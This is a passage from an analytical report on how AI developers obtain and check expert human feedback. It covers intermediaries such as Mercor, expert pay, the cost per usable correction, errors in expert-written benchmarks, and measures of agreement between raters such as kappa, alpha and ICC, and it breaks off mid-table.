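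On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. The researchers then relabelled the whole dataset with this reward model and trained a language model on it with DPO. An automated judge preferred the new model's answers to those of an SFT model 58.1% of the time. The figure was 55.7% when all the labels were human, and 52.5% with human labels for the same number of randomly chosen pairs. This is good evidence for careful selection, although the human labels came from existing datasets rather than from specialists labelling the selected pairs.

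In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) focus labelling on pairs of answers similar to those the reward model gets wrong. For each human-checked pair that it gets wrong, they retrieve up to eight similar pairs, which other models label using human-labelled examples as a guide. They retrieve fewer when the reward model is right, depending on how confident it is. Models did most of the labelling, but in a test of one round, filtering new data with human labels improved the reward model by 2.3 points on average across benchmarks, compared with 0.1 for filtering with language models alone.

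A router can also have more than two options. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling products in online retail that estimates whether a quick model answer is enough, the model should reason for longer, or a person should decide. The second option avoids wasting an expert's time on answers that a few more seconds of computation would fix.

### Searching for hard cases

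A developer can try to cause failures instead of waiting for them. Mathematicians already do this when they write problems meant to defeat the latest model. OpenAI, which worked with clinicians on mental health conversations, also tests its models on more than 1,000 difficult ones, chosen because they are likely to produce bad responses. An updated GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's guidelines in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the previous version.

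Writing test messages is particularly useful for rare events. A psychiatrist could probably write a realistic message from somebody with mania in a few minutes, instead of reading flagged messages for 3.5 hours to find one. But she can only write what she thinks of, and real patients may express themselves in ways she does not expect. The results are also a poor measure of how often the model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that its error rates on these tests do not represent normal traffic.

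### Confident errors

Suppose the model has wrongly learned that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin as long as the patient takes it with food. It gives this answer 50 times out of 50, so its measured confidence is 100%. The woman does not complain. If no pharmacist has ever corrected a similar answer, a filter trained on past edits is unlikely to flag this one. Every filter misses the error, and the developer may take the lack of flags as evidence that the model is good at drug interactions.

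In the study by Jain and colleagues, the model's confidence was above the cut-off for about 125 of its 236 wrong verdicts, so more than half of its errors would never have reached a human. Sending people more sentences would have caught some of these, but errors were much rarer above the cut-off, at about one in 13 verdicts.

Filters that learn from corrections can make the problem worse, because they keep sending experts the kinds of fault that experts have already found. In the later, fully automatic stage of the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues kept pairs without further checks whenever the reward model agreed with the existing label. If both were wrong, the error went into the training data. Using several filters helps only if they fail on different answers. In the deception tasks, Shi and colleagues found that a filter based on agreement between samples and one based on the content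 of the question missed many of the same errors.

The best protection is to keep sampling some answers at random, especially from those that the filters pass over. For example, Xu and colleagues have a person review a sample of the labels that look most reliable. This sample is less than 0.1% of the data, which is enough to reveal a basic failure at the labelling task but probably not a factual error about one drug.

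An expert who checks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no serious errors can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 1%. At four answers an hour, this takes 75 hours. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the expert would need to check about 30,000 answers. It therefore makes sense to concentrate random checks on topics where a confident error could do serious harm, such as drug interactions, even if the model's answers on them seem reliable.

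## Recruiting experts and budgeting for their time

Checking 30,000 answers at four an hour takes 7,500 hours. At $85 an hour, roughly the average rate that Mercor reported in late 2025, the wages alone would be about $640,000. A developer rarely needs a pharmacist or a tenancy lawyer year-round, so it usually buys their time through a company that recruits experts for short projects.

### From the developer to the expert

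The developer pays an intermediary for training data, and the intermediary finds and pays the experts and assigns their tasks. Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake AI, micro1 and Invisible Technologies all do this. According to Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI*, it is not unusual for a client to expect Invisible to recruit 50 experts in a field like computational biology overnight and deliver usable data within a week. Developers often buy from several intermediaries and compare the results.

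Some developers also hire experts directly. OpenAI has reportedly hired more than 100 former bankers to teach its models financial analysis. Invisible's chief executive argues that this is hard to do in house, because most projects need very specialised people for a short time. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his argument fits the way the work arrives.

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment service for software engineers, then shifted to supplying professionals who could produce training data when AI developers asked for them. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make large general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

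An intermediary with so few customers can lose business quickly. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion in June 2025, and some of Scale's customers reportedly stopped working with Scale that month (SiliconANGLE, 2025). They presumably did not want a competitor to own part of the company that knew what they were training their models on.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of an investigation by The Verge and *New York Magazine*, follows a former freelance journalist identified by the pseudonym Katya. She answered a LinkedIn advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. It led to Mercor's website, where an AI interviewer named Melvin eventually questioned her about her CV. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her work if she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software.

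Katya joined several hundred people writing example questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. The managers called the developer "the client" and never told her which company it was.

AI interviews let an intermediary screen many applicants quickly. Contrary Research describes Mercor's interview as a 20-minute video call tailored to each candidate, and Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. But an interview mostly shows how well people talk about their field, not whether they notice a wrong dose in a fluent answer. Giving each candidate a few model answers with known errors and counting how many they find would be more informative.

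### What experts earn

In late 2025 Mercor reported paying its experts over $1.5 million a day in total, at an average above $85 an hour. *When you go from $2 million a month*, by two Mercor staff, Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026), reports that by May 2026 the total was over $2 million a day, shared among more than 30,000 people active each week. Mercor's website now gives a total of $4 million a day and an average above $95 an hour. The company's page for experts gives an average of $111, and its chief executive gives about $125, as Dagens PS reported in September 2026.

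These numbers all come from Mercor, but the daily total is at least consistent with its revenue. In June 2026, gross revenue was running at about $2 billion a year, or $5.5 million a day. Roughly two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a summary of The Information's reporting. Contractors would therefore receive about $3.7 million a day.

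The rise in average pay does not necessarily mean that anybody got a raise. Mercor may simply be hiring more doctors and fewer copywriters.

Pay varies widely by profession. The table combines advertised rates from PYMNTS and Dagens PS with a figure for radiologists from Ben's Bites, a newsletter that summarised a *Financial Times* profile of Mercor.

| Expert | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 |
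| Radiologist | up to $375 |
| Doctor | $110 to $250 |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 |
| Finance expert | $60 to $180 |
| Lawyer | $60 to $150 |
| Software engineer | up to $120 |
| AI trainers in general (average) | $31 |

Other intermediaries pay similar rates. Micro1 pays about $100 an hour on average, and Surge AI's chief executive mentions rates as high as $500 for some experts. Mercor calculated the average for AI trainers in general from job sites, and that figure suggests that a specialist costs three to four times as much as a generalist. Doctors, for example, can earn good money elsewhere, which helps explain the difference. Arshom Foroutan, a doctor who works for Mercor, said that its hourly pay matches his medical salary.

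Most experts seem to do this work part-time. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $930 each per week. At $111 an hour, that is eight to nine hours of work a week. But hours vary widely, with some contractors working 10 hours a week and others 40 or more, according to Fortune (2026).

Developers may not be able to recruit more experts quickly by spending more. Mercor's chief executive claims that developers want three to four times as much expert work as the company can supply. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but rates of $400 an hour suggest that some specialists are scarce.

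### The cost of a usable correction

A developer can estimate what it will pay for each correction that is good enough to use:

cost per usable correction = (editing time × wage + review time × wage) × (1 + markup) ÷ share accepted

Suppose a pharmacist spends an hour and a half correcting an answer, and a second pharmacist spends half an hour reviewing the correction. Both earn $85 an hour, so their pay comes to $170. An intermediary adds a markup of 30%, which brings the price to $221. If the developer accepts 80% of the corrections and discards the rest, each usable one costs $221 ÷ 0.8, or about $276. Ten thousand of them cost about $2.8 million.

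Getting 10,000 usable corrections also takes 25,000 hours of work, because the pharmacists have to produce 12,500 in total. Working ten hours a week each, 250 pharmacists would need ten weeks.

The markup of 30% is probably too low for 2026. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If contractors' pay is the only direct cost, these margins equal markups of 37% and 49% on pay. Mercor expects its margin to reach 46% next year, but it also plans to sell more products that need less human labour, so the markup on an expert's hour may rise more slowly.

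| Assumptions | Cost per usable correction | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $276 | $2.8 million |
| Developer accepts 50% instead of 80% | $442 | $4.4 million |
| Correction takes 30 minutes instead of 90 | $138 | $1.4 million |
| Pay of $111 an hour and a markup of 50% | $416 | $4.2 million |
| Two doctors at $250 an hour and a markup of 50% | $938 | $9.4 million |

The formula leaves out the time experts spend on answers that need no correction. If the pharmacist reads three good answers for each one she corrects, at 15 minutes each, the original cost rises by about $104. Selecting answers more carefully could avoid much of this expense. The formula also gives no value to rejected corrections, although a reviewer can often repair one faster than a colleague could start again.

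Simple edits cost far less. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid creative writers $4 a paragraph, but that rate is a poor starting point for a medical budget because the writers didn't need to consult guidelines or drug references. The best way to choose the figures for a budget is probably a small pilot, in which a few experts correct about 50 typical answers and the developer records how long the work takes and what share of the corrections it can use.

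### Human data and computing power

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing power used to train that year's leading models. They compared the estimated combined revenue of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the reported computing cost of models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

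They also compared labelling and computing costs for two models whose developers had published their spending on computing and the amount of data they used. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, cost about $500,000 to train on roughly 140,000 examples. At an assumed $100 per example, human labelling would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used $360 of computing power and 600 examples. Labelling those at the same price would cost $60,000, or 167 times as much.

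The $100 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. Zhu and Kang point out that labelling would still cost more than computing at a tenth of that price. For MiniMax-M1, the two costs would be equal at $3.57 per example. A pharmacist's correction costs far more, but a mathematics problem copied with its answer from an existing collection might cost almost nothing. MiniMax described its data as carefully selected, which could mean that people wrote little of it for the project. Both computing figures also seem to leave out the cost of pre-training the underlying model.

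The figure of 3.1 has other weaknesses. The labelling companies' revenue includes payments from businesses that do not build leading models, and payments for data used in many models besides those on Zhu and Kang's list. For training costs, Zhu and Kang counted only the final run of each model, which leaves out what developers spend on experiments, failed runs and models they never release.

Zhu and Kang report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They attribute the increase in labelling costs largely to Mercor and do not expect it to continue. The 88-fold figure is very unlikely to describe total spending. Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, so growth at that rate would mean that all the labelling companies together earned only a few tens of millions of dollars in 2023. The figure may be an average of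 the companies' separate growth rates.

More recent figures suggest that human data is a fairly small part of a large developer's budget. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent roughly $19 billion on research and development in 2025. According to The Decoder, it planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026. Mercor's revenue is about $2 billion a year, Surge's has passed $1 billion, and Scale expected $2 billion for 2025. Even if OpenAI were the only customer of all three, their combined revenue of about $5 billion would be 16% of its planned 2026 training budget.

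OpenAI's own forecast was much lower. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* mentions $500 million a year for training data, falling to $200 million towards the end of the decade. The forecast seems to be from about 2024, since it expected far less revenue for 2025 than OpenAI earned. The intermediaries have grown since then, so a fall looks unlikely.

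Zhu and Kang are probably right that good human data can cost more than the final training run of a small or specialised model, but this doesn't show that human data is the main cost of developing a leading model. A large developer can afford $2.8 million for 10,000 corrections, and may find it harder to recruit 250 suitable pharmacists. For a university group with a few thousand dollars of computing power, the experts would be by far the largest expense.

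### Does a draft save time?

An hour and a half is a long time to correct one answer, and we might expect an expert to work faster from the model's draft than from a blank page. The best evidence on whether drafts save time comes from doctors who answer patients' messages. They are not producing training data, but hospital software records how long they take.

In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024), Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues studied 122 doctors at UC San Diego Health. The 52 volunteers were randomly assigned to receive AI drafts either immediately or after three weeks, and could start from the draft or from a blank reply. The other 70 doctors received no drafts. The researchers compared 10,679 replies from before and after the drafts became available.

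Doctors' reading time rose by 21.8%. This included time spent on the draft, because reading time was counted until the doctor began a reply. Among the doctors who received drafts immediately, median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31. Writing time fell by 5.9%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 16.6% fall to a 6.2% rise, so doctors may have saved no writing time. Replies became 17.9% longer.

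In one example, a patient wrote about a painful elbow, and the 103-word draft suggested that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. In her 59-word reply, the doctor kept the opening sentence, about a knee that had improved, and replaced the rest with advice to come in for an examination first. She may have saved a few seconds of typing, but she had to read the draft and reject most of it.

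*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. One followed 162 clinicians and found no change in reading or writing time, although the clinicians reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. In a smaller study, 13 retina specialists said they answered faster when editing a draft than when writing their own reply. People may well find editing easier and assume it is quicker, so a developer should rely on recorded times.

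Good drafts could be saving doctors time without changing these averages much. In the three studies in Hu and colleagues' review that measured use across a whole trial, clinicians used only 12% to 20% of drafts. If a doctor uses one draft in five, and each draft she uses saves a fifth of the time, the average saving is 4%. Tai-Seale and colleagues could easily have missed an effect that small.

Drafts should help more when there is more to write. The doctors typically spent about a minute on a reply, so a draft could save them little typing, whereas a pharmacist might need half an hour to write a full reference answer. But the pharmacist must look up the drug interaction with or without a draft, and a longer draft contains more claims to check. She also could not safely skim it, because about 7% of GPT-4's drafts in one study of hypothetical cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or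 death.

If a developer wants to know what was wrong with a model's answer, an expert has to read it even if they then write a new one. The developer could therefore use its pilot to compare how long the same experts take to edit some answers and to write new ones after reading others. Until it has done this, it would be optimistic to budget for editing to save much time.

### Time limits, pay and cancelled projects

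Short deadlines and uncertain work can make corrections worse and the job unpleasant. Bianet, a Turkish news site, interviewed a communications expert, identified as Victoria, who worked for an unnamed intermediary. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she received no pay for tasks that ran over. The number of workers tripled, and her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours over her last two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about changing guidelines.

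A fixed time limit does the most damage to difficult corrections, where an expert is needed most. Suppose a pharmacist has 45 minutes per answer. She can correct a familiar mistake about ibuprofen in that time, but an unusual drug interaction may require an hour of reading. If she isn't paid for the extra time, she has good reason to submit an unfinished correction or skip the case.

The developer may gain little by hurrying the work. Under the formula, cutting the editing time from 90 minutes to 60 reduces the cost from $276 to $207. But if the hurried work also reduces the share accepted from 80% to 60%, the cost returns to $276. Those percentages are illustrative, as Bianet did not measure the quality of anybody's work.

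Cancelling a project early wastes the money spent on training experts. Katya's first project stopped two days after she began, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Mercor offered her another on a Sunday evening with 45 minutes' notice, and she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. If each expert needs five paid hours to learn the guidelines, training costs about $550 per expert, including the original markup. Spread over 40 usable corrections, this adds $14 to each one. If the project ends after only two usable corrections per expert, training adds $276 to each one and doubles its cost.

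Pay cuts may also drive away the people with the best alternatives. Joe Wilkins of Futurism reported in late 2025 that Mercor was ending thousands of contracts and restarting the work at much lower rates. According to AI Productivity, a less reliable source, the original project employed about 5,000 people, and Mercor said the new arrangement offered steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours. Those terms might suit someone who needs a regular income, but a doctor with a full-time job is unlikely to want more hours for less money.

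We can't easily tell how common these problems are, because the most detailed accounts come from a handful of anonymous workers. But Business Insider heard similar accounts when it questioned more than 60 data labellers, according to Минфин's *Стартап Mercor платит более $1 млн в день экспертам в различных областях* (2026). They could earn thousands of dollars a month, but the work was often monotonous and chaotic. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to a $12.5 million settlement over complaints that included unpaid waiting time and misclassifying employees as contractors. Surge AI faces similar claims in court.

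The companies dispute some complaints and accept others. Before the settlement, Scale responded to workers' complaints by saying it had taken steps to address them or by stressing its commitment to fair pay. Mercor told *The Wall Street Journal*, in an article that Mint republished, that its time-tracking software ensures people work during paid hours and don't use AI to do the work for them. In the same article, an academic objected that her contract seemed to give away rights to her research papers. Mercor replied that the contract covers only material a worker chooses to use in a project.

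Brazeal and Shimozawa report that project leaders at Mercor recorded completed tasks in a spreadsheet and issued bonuses by hand, so they sometimes forgot a bonus or mistyped the amount. The company now keeps an audit record of every bonus on its platform and plans to automate most payments for completed tasks.

Better payment systems will not help if time limits remain too short. Reviewers are usually contractors too, and if they also have to hurry, they may accept corrections they would otherwise have sent back. The acceptance rate would then stay at 80%, and the developer would record a saving of $69 per correction but train its model on worse data.

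## Checking the experts' work and handling their disagreements

Reviewers sometimes accept bad corrections, so a developer has to test the experts and recheck some of their work. It also has to decide what to do when two experts disagree and neither has made a mistake.

### Tests, known errors and second opinions

A qualification test with known errors has to be fairly long to screen out weak candidates. Suppose each candidate corrects ten model answers, each with one serious error, and passes by finding at least seven. A pharmacist who finds 80% of such errors on average would pass 88% of the time, but one who finds only 60% would still pass 38% of the time. With 40 answers and a pass mark of 28, these chances would be about 96% and 13%. But at 15 minutes per answer, the longer test takes ten hours, and few busy specialists would take it unpaid.

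A cheaper option is to keep testing experts while they work. The developer mixes in answers whose faults it already knows and records how many of those faults each expert finds. If one answer in 20 is a test, this adds about 5% to the cost, and it can reveal that a good expert has become tired or careless. The planted faults need to resemble real ones, though, because a dose ten times too high is much easier to spot than a missing warning. The method also relies on the developer's answer key being right.

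A second review works best when the reviewer forms an opinion before seeing the first expert's, since people easily miss errors in a fluent draft. *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models make decisions that fit a given character, used this kind of blind check. Three experts who had not helped build the test each chose among four options without seeing the answer key. All three chose the option in the key on 157 of 176 questions, and two of them did on the other 19. A fourth expert then reviewed those 19 and approved the key every time, but this is weaker evidence than the blind choices because the fourth expert had seen the key.

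Intermediaries also forbid experts to use AI to do their work. Mercor's spokeswoman admitted that some contractors had broken this rule by using AI to critique AI, Mint reports. Cheating is tempting because a chatbot can produce a plausible critique in seconds. The developer then pays specialist rates for text it could have generated itself. Worse, if the contractor's chatbot makes the same mistake of calling ibuprofen safe with warfarin, the critique will confirm the error. Mercor's time-tracking software may discourage cheating, but it presumably can't detect AI use on a contractor's phone. Planting errors that chatbots usually miss and specialists usually find would help to identify cheats.

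Models can find mistakes that experts have overlooked, so a complete ban on AI may go too far. A reasonable compromise is for the expert to record her own verdict before consulting a model.

### Errors in expert-made tests

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, needed rechecking even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. People then checked the problems thoroughly. The revised version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12.

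The mathematicians weren't necessarily careless. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours to solve, so a reviewer may need just as long to verify the answer independently.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields, spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for research, later estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading according to published literature.

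*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports a lower figure from the exam makers' own check. It estimates that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public questions, and with about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The check used several reviewers and let question writers reply to objections. If one dissenting reviewer were enough to flag a question, the 18% would rise to 25%. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore be due to different rules for counting an error.

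A third audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered the whole exam. Outside specialists judged each question, several models tried to solve it eight times, and experts at Alibaba made the final decision. They accepted only 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged. Two separate teams proposed repairs for the faulty ones, and the Alibaba experts settled on a corrected version of 1,143. The remaining 689 are uncertain.

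The share of wrong answers may be lower than three-quarters, because some of the listed faults concern only the notation or the explanation, and a question could be uncertain only because the auditors lacked the right specialist. But where the problem or answer had been wrong, models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the repair. Alibaba develops its own models and used model answers as evidence, which might have pulled some corrections towards the answers models tend to give.

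Makers of a test can also miss errors when they recheck it themselves. *SALUS* (2026) examined BIRD, a test in which models turn questions into database queries. The researchers drew 200 of its 1,534 development tasks at random and found errors in 68. BIRD's own team reviewed the test by hand and released an update in November 2025, but the update changed only 21 of those 68.

Selecting questions that models fail raises the error rate. Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models got wrong, and a model will nearly always fail a question whose official answer is incorrect. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and get 50 of the answers wrong. If models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, the filter leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 bad ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to 21%. Intermediaries that ask experts for problems the model cannot solve run the same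 risk, so a developer should check these problems more thoroughly than ordinary corrections.

All of these are test sets. Developers rarely publish their training corrections, so outsiders cannot audit them in the same way. The error rate in corrections could well be lower for routine work, since advice about ibuprofen is easier to verify than research mathematics. It could also be higher, because perhaps two people ever read a given correction, while thousands of researchers use a public test and have reason to complain about its errors. A wrong correction also trains the model to give wrong answers, whereas a wrong test answer only makes a good model look slightly worse.

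### Measuring agreement

Experts would agree on how to correct many of these errors once somebody pointed them out, but other disagreements persist. To see how serious those are, a developer has several experts rate the same answers independently and compares their ratings.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers that two experts rate the same. It can be high even when their judgments have little in common. Suppose two doctors each call 70% of answers acceptable. If they chose those answers at random, they would both accept 49% of answers (0.7 × 0.7) and both reject 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree on 58% by chance.

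Now suppose they actually agree on 74%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Out of 100 answers, these doctors both accept 57 and both reject 17. They disagree on the other 26, so when one doctor rejects an answer, the other accepts it 43% of the time.

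Raw agreement is most misleading when faults are rare. If each doctor rejects 5 answers in 100 and they share only one rejection, their raw agreement is 92%, but kappa is only 0.16. The doctors were hired to find bad answers, yet they hardly agree on which ones are bad. OpenAI's report that its clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often they used each rating.

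Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters, and still works if some ratings are missing:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha can treat a gap between ratings of 1 and 5 as more serious than a gap between 4 and 5. A negative alpha means that the raters disagree more than they would by chance. Researchers commonly want an alpha of at least 0.67 or 0.70 before they rely on a set of ratings.

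The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It estimates what share of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or random error. Researchers often treat an ICC below 0.40 as poor and one of 0.75 or more as excellent. They can calculate it for a single rater's scores or for the average of several raters' scores. The average is more reliable because individual quirks partly cancel out.

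These measures all depend on the answers as well as the experts. If nearly every answer deserves a 4, small differences in taste make up most of the variation, and the ICC will be low even if the experts are rarely more than a point apart.

### Three psychiatrists

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, examined expert disagreement in mental health, where bad answers can be fatal. They wrote messages from imaginary users with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or compulsions, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each produced 90 responses, 360 in total.

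Three certified psychiatrists rated each response without knowing which model had produced it. They scored eight factors, each on a five-point scale with written descriptions of the scores. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. The table gives the ICC for a single rater and Krippendorff's alpha.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha |
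|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |
| All factors together | 0.269 | 0.147 |

Every figure is poor. Even correctness, which we might expect to be fairly objective, had an ICC of only 0.204. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the overall ICC to 0.525, which still counts only as fair. By the standard formula, reaching 0.75 overall would take the averaged scores of nine similar psychiatrists, and reaching it for boundaries would take 32.

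The psychiatrists disagreed a good deal on every topic, and most on some of the most dangerous ones. Their ratings of a response typically lay 0.598 points from the average when the response might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The abstract lists suicide and self-harm as the topics with the most disagreement, but the detailed results show a slightly higher figure, 0.602, for responses that might reinforce hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance, but it is small, at 0.137 points on a five-point scale.

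Interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with each psychiatrist helped explain why. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt somebody, and generally passed those that could not. Expert B wanted responses that would lead the user to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold response would make the user close the chat. Expert C considered how a response's effect might vary between cultures, and gave the lowest scores overall.

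The experts disagreed most clearly on boundaries, meaning how well a response makes the limits of an AI clear. Expert C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, so Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Expert A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy, and gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. Both psychiatrists understood the scale but had different opinions about what an AI ought to tell people.

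Jafari and colleagues conclude that better training of raters would not remove such disagreement, and that labels averaged across experts reflect nobody's clinical judgement. The interviews support this conclusion for boundaries, but it is less certain for the other factors. Severity and likelihood of harm, for instance, had a correlation of 0.914, which suggests that the psychiatrists used one general impression of risk for both and that better definitions might have helped. The paper also describes the harm scales inconsistently, first with 5 as the best score and later with high scores meaning more harm, so it is unclear whether Expert C, whose harm scores averaged above 4.7, saw the most danger in the responses or the least.

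Part of the disagreement would also matter less in preference data, because a strict expert and a lenient one can give very different scores and still agree on which of two answers is better. But this would not help with boundaries, where Expert C gave nearly every response the same score and so showed almost no preference among them.

With three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, the study shows that this level of disagreement can occur, not that it is typical.

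### Clinicians who agreed

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found much better agreement on a similar subject. They tested VERA-MH, a method for evaluating how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Models played users with different levels of risk in 90 conversations with chatbots. Six clinicians from Spring Health, a mental health company, rated the conversations, with three rating each one.

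The clinicians judged whether the chatbot detected signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human care, was supportive and respected the limits of an AI. They rated its behaviour on each of these five aspects of safety as best practice, suboptimal, potentially very harmful or not relevant. They reached these ratings by filling in a form with 30 specific items, and the most serious fault determined the result.

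This produced 450 sets of three ratings, or 1,350 pairs. The ratings differed in 229 pairs (17%), whereas about 72% would have differed by chance, given how often the clinicians used each category. The unrounded figures give the study's alpha of 0.77, compared with 0.147 for the psychiatrists.

Several differences between the studies could account for the gap:

- **The questions.** A psychiatrist had to decide how empathetic a response was on a scale from 1 to 5. A VERA-MH clinician decided whether the chatbot had asked at least one clear question about suicidal thoughts.
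- **Prior decisions.** VERA-MH rates a chatbot as suboptimal if it fails to mention that it is an AI. This is the very point on which Experts A and C disagreed, and the form settled it before anybody rated a conversation.
- **The raters.** Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialisms and outlooks. The Spring Health clinicians shared an employer, and perhaps its habits and rules on risk.
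- **Training.** The clinicians received feedback after every 30 conversations, while the psychiatrists had a single session at the start.
- **The material.** About 31% of the VERA-MH ratings were best practice and 24% were potentially very harmful. With such varied behaviour, it is easier for raters to agree on which conversations are better.

No experiment separates these explanations, but there is some evidence that the form mattered more than the shared employer. Bentley and colleagues gave the same form to GPT-4o, which lacked the other raters' experience of working at Spring Health. When they counted it as an additional rater, alpha hardly changed, at 0.76.

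Even so, at least one clinician dissented in a quarter of the 450 cases. In the most common type of disagreement, which was also the most extreme, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "potentially very harmful". This is partly due to the form, because reading one item differently can move a rating from one end of the scale to the other.

High agreement also doesn't prove the ratings are right. If the form left out an important danger, the clinicians could all miss it and alpha would remain high. The researchers, who all work for the company and own shares in it, recommend a further test with clinicians from elsewhere.

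### Criteria that experts cannot state

If a detailed form helps so much, a developer might also ask each expert to write down their criteria and give them to the model. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, with nine experts in language technology and IT. The experts scored business proposals for qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness, then described their professional background, explained how they assigned scores and gave reasons for their scores on a few examples.

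The researchers then tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, predict each expert's exact scores. Without any information about the expert, it was right 34% of the time for the easiest expert to imitate and 2% for the hardest. Fine-tuning it on a few of that expert's scores raised the 2% to 29%.

The experts' explanations were less useful. One set of tests used a technique that makes small, targeted changes to the model's parameters. For seven of the nine experts, the technique worked better with only the expert's background than with her stated criteria added. For one expert, adding the criteria reduced accuracy from 32% to 18%.

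One possible reason is that experts rely on experience they cannot easily put into words. Another is that they wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been justifying their scores rather than describing how they reached them. A larger model might also have made better use of the explanations. The study is therefore weak evidence against written criteria in general. In VERA-MH, the criteria came first and the clinicians had to follow them, which is much easier than explaining a judgement afterwards.

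The experts also disagreed with their own earlier scores. When they rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, while 37.5% had risen by one point and 25% had fallen by one. Lin and colleagues do not state how many scores this involved, and the percentages could come from as few as eight. The check is still worth copying, because a developer can measure an expert's consistency by giving her some of her earlier cases again without telling her. That consistency probably limits how often she will agree with other experts.

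### Turning several opinions into training data

A model has to give the user one reply, even when its experts disagree. Suppose a user describes feeling low, and the model has produced two answers. Both suggest seeing a therapist, but the second also mentions that it comes from an AI and not a professional. Expert A gives both answers a 4 on boundaries, Expert B gives both a 3, and Expert C gives the first a 2 and the second a 4. These scores are invented, but they fit the views Experts A and C expressed in their interviews.

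| Remedy | What the developer trains on | Likely effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
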